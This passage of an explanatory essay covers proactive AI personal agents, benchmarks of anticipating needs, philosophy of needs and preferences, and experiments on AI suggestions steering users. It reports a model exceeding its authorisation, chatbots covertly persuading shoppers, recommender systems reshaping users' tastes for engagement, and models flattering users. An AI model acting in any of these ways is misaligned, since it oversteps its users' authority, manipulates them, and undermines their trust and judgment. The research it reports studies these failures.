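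Three more ambitious products followed in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes it as an agent that helps people book travel and manage email, and reports that it quickly reached millions of downloads. A Yahoo Finance reporter who used Muse found that it sometimes makes mistakes but generally works well for ordinary users, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*. Muse's popularity shows that people want help with chores, but it is little evidence that Muse anticipates needs, since users may be telling it what to do.

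OpenAI launched its own agents, called dots, at the end of September. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". A dot is supposed to catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill, for instance. It might also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check whether the shop matches prices, and start a refund request once the user approves. These examples describe what OpenAI wants dots to do and don't show how often dots succeed.

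Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts a more specific story from the launch, though it is a single story and comes from the seller. One tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot detected the omission, prepared an invoice and sent it after getting approval. This is harder than it sounds, because a missing invoice leaves no message in anyone's inbox. The dot had to infer the omission from what normally follows an article, much as the valet who coughed at the porter relied on knowing what normally happened at that hour.

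An OpenAI dot can do much less when nobody has asked it for anything. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, it may then save private notes and read the sources it has permission to use. Its research tools cannot send messages to other people, change content in connected apps, or control a browser or computer, and users cannot lift these restrictions. When a dot does take action, built-in rules determine when it needs approval, and users can add their own rules.

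Limiting a model's tools is safer than relying on the model to hold back. CBS News reports that the day before the launch, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell slightly short on staying within its scope and authorisation. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the same weakness on a small scale when it added to the "kitchen sneakers" message.

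Anthropic's Claude Duet, announced in October, runs on the same Opus 5.5 model and is aimed at professionals and small-business owners. It sends a morning briefing based on the user's email, calendar and other apps, then checks them every few hours. Duet needs the user's approval to send messages, make payments, sign documents or delete files, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. It is not allowed to trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user approves.

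Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, Rooprai reported for Reuters in *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. The company also says it is still testing Duet's judgment about when to message people, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

The traveller would run into several of these limits. If the airline emailed her about the delay, a dot could read the email, look up the last train and note the problem, but it could not use its research tools to write to her host. Duet might not see the email for hours, because it does not check continuously. If the airline announced the delay at nine in the evening, she could be in the air before the next check.

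Both designs have stricter requirements for actions where a mistake would do more harm. A dot can make a private note on weak evidence, but a person has to approve a message to the host.

### What people do with the suggestions

Field studies are small compared with the market for these products. The trials of Gumbo and SpotMe and the two-week study of well-timed suggestions involved only 39 people in total. Their results suggest that some people welcome unprompted help and that timing affects how they receive it, but the samples are too small to estimate how often people in general would accept, ignore or resent it.

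A company with millions of users could quickly find out whether its assistant finds needs nobody has stated. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said releasing dots to a limited group at first would help the company learn how people use them. Ortiz describes the launch as generally well received, which is a useful sign, but satisfied users may value a dot mainly for the work they assign to it.

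Acceptance rates alone can't show how well an assistant finds unstated needs, because they leave out the needs it missed. A better trial would give everyone the same assistant and turn off its unprompted help for a random half. Researchers could then count forgotten invoices, missed appointments and late fees in both groups, and ask people at the end whether they wanted the feature on. If the half with unprompted help had fewer of these problems and most of them chose to keep it, that would be strong evidence that the assistant had found real needs without interrupting people too much.

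### Seeing more or interpreting better

An assistant that reads someone's mail, calendar and messages may know things their closest friends don't. So when it anticipates a need, it may have done so because it had more information rather than because it was better at interpreting it.

Several of the benchmarks show that proactivity depends partly on access to context. *π-BENCH* tested this by deleting the earlier sessions that a later task depended on. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points, while completeness fell by only 2.5 because the simulated user eventually supplied the missing information. GPT-5.4's proactivity score on these tasks fell from 78.5% to 64.9%.

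In *HALO*, the judges accepted 59% of reminders when the assistant had first read something in the stored records, compared with 41% when it hadn't. Part of that gap arises because the better models also look things up more often. When Pei and colleagues compared reminders at the same point in the same scenario and allowed for differences between models, the advantage shrank from 18 points to 9, which is still sizeable.

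More material doesn't always help, though. *Anticipate and Learn* includes a version of the assistant that searched between messages without first predicting what the user might need. It anticipated nothing, and users asked almost as many questions as they did with an assistant that made no preparations. On the *KnowU-Bench* tasks that depended on knowing the user, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 14% of the time with the whole log and 20% with only selected excerpts. Another small model, UI-Venus, did slightly better with the whole log. An assistant with a complete record of someone's life still faces the relevance problem Dreyfus raised, because it has to work out which parts matter.

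All ten models in *HALO* could search the same records, yet their scores ranged from 30% to 73%. Much of the difference between assistants must therefore come from interpretation, and part of that skill is deciding what to look up.

The companies' own examples vary in how much interpretation they require. Anyone who sees both bills can tell that the second is higher, so catching the increase depends almost entirely on access to them. The forgotten invoice requires more interpretation, because the dot had to detect that something was missing. The Taiwan suggestion requires the most, because the dates when train tickets go on sale don't come up in a conversation about holidays. Catching every price rise would not show that a machine could tell when a guest is tired, though a person who only wants the result may not care about the difference.

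People also anticipate needs better when they have more information. A secretary who opens someone's post will notice needs that a more perceptive friend misses, and this is generally seen as a legitimate advantage. A fair comparison between a person and a machine would give both the same information.

The benchmarks don't measure the risks of giving an agent access to personal data. Some security professionals advise people to limit what they share with such agents, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Search Engine Journal reports that disconnecting an app from a dot stops the dot from reading anything new but does not erase what it has already saved, and that users could not view or edit individual memories at launch. Other companies can also refuse access, as an e-commerce company did when it blocked Muse from its shopping site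 soon after Muse appeared, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet*.

Some relevant information never reaches an app, such as a phone call in which the traveller's father offers to collect her. A colleague who overheard the call would know she didn't need a car.

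## Does a need exist before it is met?

The traveller's assistant doesn't know that her father has offered to collect her, but a machine that had heard the call could use that fact. Some philosophers think there is nothing definite to know about other needs until something meets them. If they are right, even an assistant with complete information about the traveller could not predict everything she will need.

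### Finding out what was missing

Dreyfus devotes a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* to this idea, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Todes. He argues that when we feel a need, we don't at first know what it is for. We feel restless or uncomfortable and search until something relieves the feeling. We have no description of what we lack, so we can't compare the things we try against it. Todes called the first satisfaction of a need a "creative discovery". The need already existed in a general form, and only became specific when it was satisfied.

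Dreyfus's clearest example is a man who falls in love. Before he meets the woman, he does not need her. Once he finds the relationship satisfying, he needs her specifically and comes to believe he had needed her all along. Dreyfus thinks this hindsight is misleading, because the need was indefinite until something satisfied it. Following Kierkegaard, he adds that nobody could have predicted such a change from the man's earlier concerns.

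Dreyfus concludes that because a digital computer is always in one determinate state or another, it could never simulate needs like this. That doesn't follow, because a computer in an exact state can still represent something unsettled, such as a 40% chance of rain. An assistant could similarly record that the traveller wants company without recording whose.

His point about prediction is more interesting. A friend who knows the man well might introduce him to someone, expect them to get on, and be right. So there can be facts in advance about what would satisfy him if he came across it. But he might have been equally happy with any of several women, in which case the introduction helped settle which one he came to need. On this version of the argument, a helper who chooses what to offer sometimes also helps determine what the other person needs. This doesn't limit how accurately a machine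 could predict that an offer will succeed.

### An offer that the other person completes

Charles Taylor, who gave Dreyfus the example of the jockey's mother, thinks people also change when they come to understand themselves better. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he describes man as "a self-interpreting animal". Suppose the traveller realises that what she has been calling tiredness is really dread of tomorrow's meeting. Realising this changes what she feels. She may be relieved or ashamed, and she may now need to talk to a colleague more than she needs sleep. Taylor writes that such clarity "changes the object known". Putting an emotion into words can have a similar effect, according to *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*. But Taylor doesn't think that believing something about yourself is enough to make it true. People can be wrong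 about themselves, and he thinks such mistakes often involve self-delusion or repressed feelings.

Hans-Georg Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1960) treats understanding as a kind of conversation. Each side starts with its own assumptions, and if the conversation goes well, both revise them and come to see the subject in a way that neither did before. Gadamer criticised people who understand others only by predicting them from typical behaviour. He also criticised those who claim to understand others better than they understand themselves. He saw this claim as a way of dominating people, often in the name of helping them. Mrs Wilson, who knows what her employers need before they do, makes roughly that claim, although as a housekeeper she has little power to dominate them.

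If Taylor and Gadamer are right, anticipating a need is sometimes more like making a suggestion that helps the other person define the need than like forecasting it. For example, the assistant might mention a hotel next to the airport. The traveller hadn't considered one, but the thought of a quiet room might make her realise how little she wants to talk to anyone tonight. Or she might realise that she wants to see her friend, even for only ten minutes. Her need becomes more definite either way, so the suggestion can be useful even if she turns it down, whereas a forecast that she would want the hotel would have been wrong.

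The assistant should change too. If she turns down the hotel, it has learned something about the friendship that was not in her calendar, and it should be slower to suggest hotels on her next visit.

### Insulin before 1921

Many needs don't depend on anyone's interpretation. People with type 1 diabetes needed insulin long before researchers isolated it in 1921, though neither they nor their doctors could have asked for it then. Thirsty people need water, and a traveller who can't walk ten miles at midnight needs a lift if the trains have stopped, whether or not she has noticed.

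The philosopher David Wiggins explained the difference between needs and wants in "Claims of Need". Wants depend on how a person thinks about things, so a traveller can want to catch a train that doesn't exist. Her needs depend on how the world is, so if a night bus is the only way to reach her friend's house, she needs the bus even if she has never heard of it.

Wiggins also distinguished needs that depend on a purpose someone happens to have from needs in a stronger sense. The traveller needs the bus only because she wants to get to the house. A diabetic needs insulin in the stronger sense, because she would be harmed without it in any realistic scenario. Needs also differ in how serious and urgent they are, and in whether something else would do.

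Wiggins accepted that ideas of harm vary to some extent between cultures, and this leaves some room for Taylor's point. Nobody doubts that a diabetic suffers harm without insulin. Whether an evening alone would harm the traveller depends much more on what she makes of it. Her possible needs vary widely in this respect:

| Possible need | What makes it a need | How definite it is before anyone offers |
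|---|---|---|
| Medicine she has run out of | Her illness | Completely, even if she has forgotten it |
| A way to reach her friend's house | Her plans and the timetable | Completely, although a car, a bus or her father would do |
| Someone to tell the host | The host's habits and feelings | Mostly, although the host may not have decided how late is too late |
| A later meeting | How much rest and looking professional matter to her | Partly |
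| Company or quiet when she arrives | How she feels and how she understands the feeling | Perhaps hardly at all |

Today's assistants deal mostly with needs like those near the top, such as unpaid invoices and missed refunds, where there is usually a fact for the machine to get right. Dreyfus seems right about some of the needs near the bottom, but machines are at no particular disadvantage there, because the traveller's friends have no fact to look up either. Dreyfus did not think every need was like falling in love. He accepted that many of our goals are quite explicit, and he complained that Heidegger in effect treated all human activity as artistic creation.

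### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that preferences can be surprisingly indefinite even when the options are simple sums of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average payoffs. One pair was:

- **The safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
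- **The riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They had rated their preferences as just as strong in these cases as in the consistent ones, so indifference doesn't explain this.

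Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports the same pattern among 44 gamblers who played with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. With favourable bets, these gamblers put the higher price on the riskier bet in 185 of the 229 cases (81%) where they had chosen the safer one.

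Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He quotes a joke in which a baseball umpire says that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them. If preferences are like this, the traveller may favour one option when an assistant asks her to choose between a taxi and the night bus, and the other when it asks what each is worth to her. There may be no fact about which answer is right.

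Preferences can become more stable with practice. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A traveller who has taken both the taxi and the bus twenty times probably knows which she prefers. The experiments also concern preferences rather than needs. A diabetic who gave inconsistent answers about how much insulin was worth to her would still need it just as much.

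People may also have stable tastes that they don't report. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities mattered to them in AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people choose in general improved them by 1.11. Features not mentioned in the survey, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities were. An assistant that relied on people's stated values would therefore miss much of what they rate highly.

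### Suggestions that change minds

If people form some preferences as they go along, whoever makes the suggestions can influence those preferences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

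People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most people with an assistant thought its suggestions were balanced. Some probably accepted suggestions to save effort, since the effect on the posts was larger among people who finished quickly. But people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's side.

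Later work found similar effects on other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) found that live suggestions changed people's views more than the same points shown as static text, so new information can't be the whole explanation. The views of the more than 2,500 participants in its two experiments moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Warning participants about the bias, before or after, didn't help, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

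This also happens when people only read. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI-generated summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support. Machines can also influence how people judge each other's emotions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about 33% of the time.

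Opinions about the death penalty are very different from needs, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied something closer to an assistant's work. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could identify the promoted books afterwards. People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

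| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

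The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no more likely than the others to suit the readers, and persuasion must have produced most of the difference between 61% and the 20% expected by chance. Yet when people were offered a dollar in place of the book, roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, that share fell by only about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

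Salvi and colleagues think the chatbots generated real conviction. It is also possible that many books would have pleased the same reader about equally, just as several women might have suited Dreyfus's man. In that case, the chatbots did readers little harm, but the readers' acceptance doesn't show that the chatbots found the books they needed.

Asking people what they need does not fully protect them from this kind of steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping assistant to study how a platform could steer customers through its choice of questions. Suppose the fastest taxi firm pays a travel app, and the app asks a traveller how much she values speed but never asks about price. Even if she answers truthfully and the app makes an honest recommendation based on her answer, she may still get the wrong taxi, because she cares more about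 price. The simulation shows that this can happen, but it does not measure how much real customers lose.

### Making people easier to predict

An assistant can change what people want even if nobody intends it to or has paid for influence. Suppose developers reward an assistant for every suggestion a traveller accepts. At first, she prefers the night bus after 60% of late landings and a taxi after the rest. If the assistant always suggests the bus, she will accept an average of 12 suggestions in 20 such trips.

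Another assistant always suggests a taxi. On average, she accepts only two of the first five suggestions. But suppose she then gets out of the habit of checking the bus times and starts accepting a taxi 95% of the time. She would then accept about 14 of the remaining 15 suggestions, for a total of about 16. The assistant earns a higher reward because it has made her easier to predict, although a taxi would have suited her original preferences on only eight trips.

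Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, produced a similar result with simulated users of a recommender system, which is software that selects what to show people. These users behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes, and they tended to adopt tastes that they expected the system to satisfy. The researchers compared a short-sighted system, which aimed for immediate engagement, with one that planned ahead. They also trained a version of the system with a safeguard, which gave equal weight to all three measures in this table:

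| System | Score by users' current tastes | Score by their original tastes | Score by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planned ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planned ahead, with safeguard | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead scored best on the first measure, the only one that matters if developers reward engagement alone. Its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The safeguard largely solved this problem but reduced engagement somewhat.

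Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that the system could gain by changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like this. Their results don't show that any assistant on sale changes people's tastes, but they do show that an assistant's acceptance rate could rise either because it has learned what the traveller wants or because its suggestions have changed what she wants.

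### Discovered or created?

Human helpers also create needs that they then meet. If Mrs Wilson has served dinner at eight for twenty years, her employers get hungry at eight partly because of her, which makes their hunger much easier to anticipate. Waiters and shop assistants also influence what people want. The study of sad and happy faces found that interacting with a biased AI increased people's bias more than interacting with other people did. The writing, search and shopping experiments didn't compare machines with people. Salvi and colleagues, for example, compared their chatbots with a search page rather than a human bookseller. These experiments therefore don't show that machines are better than people at changing what someone thinks or chooses.

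One clear difference is scale, because Mrs Wilson influences a single household while one model can make the same suggestion to millions of people. Machines may also disagree with people less often than other people do. A blunt friend might tell the traveller that she needs to stop booking the last flight. The Transmitter describes a 2026 study in which 11 AI models affirmed people's positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering responses more and were more likely to come back for them.

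It is hard to tell by asking a person afterwards whether an assistant discovered a need or created one. If Dreyfus is right, people who find something satisfying believe they needed it all along, so they could sincerely give the same answer in both cases.

A better test is to vary the suggestion at random. The assistant could suggest a taxi to half of a large group of late travellers and the night bus to the other half. If about 80% of each half take a taxi, most of them probably preferred one already. If each half mostly takes whatever the assistant suggested, the suggestion largely created the preference. By this standard, the chatbots created many of the preferences for sponsored books. The test compares groups, so it can't show whether a particular traveller would have wanted a taxi anyway.

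Researchers could also compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, much as Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a baseline. But a difference between the groups would not prove that the assistant created a need. A diabetic can need insulin without asking for it because nobody has told them about it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method would flag some harmless changes as suspicious.

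Wiggins's emphasis on harm suggests looking at how the person was doing before the offer. Someone with untreated diabetes is thirsty and losing weight before anyone mentions insulin. By contrast, a traveller who began to feel deprived without the airport lounge only after a free trial probably has a need that the trial created. Dreyfus's man falls between the two. If he was lonely before he met anyone, his need for love was already there, but his need for this woman was new.

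Creating a need isn't always wrong. A man who takes a friend to her first opera may leave her with an expensive new need, and she will probably be grateful. She would have more reason to object if she learned that he earned a commission on the tickets.
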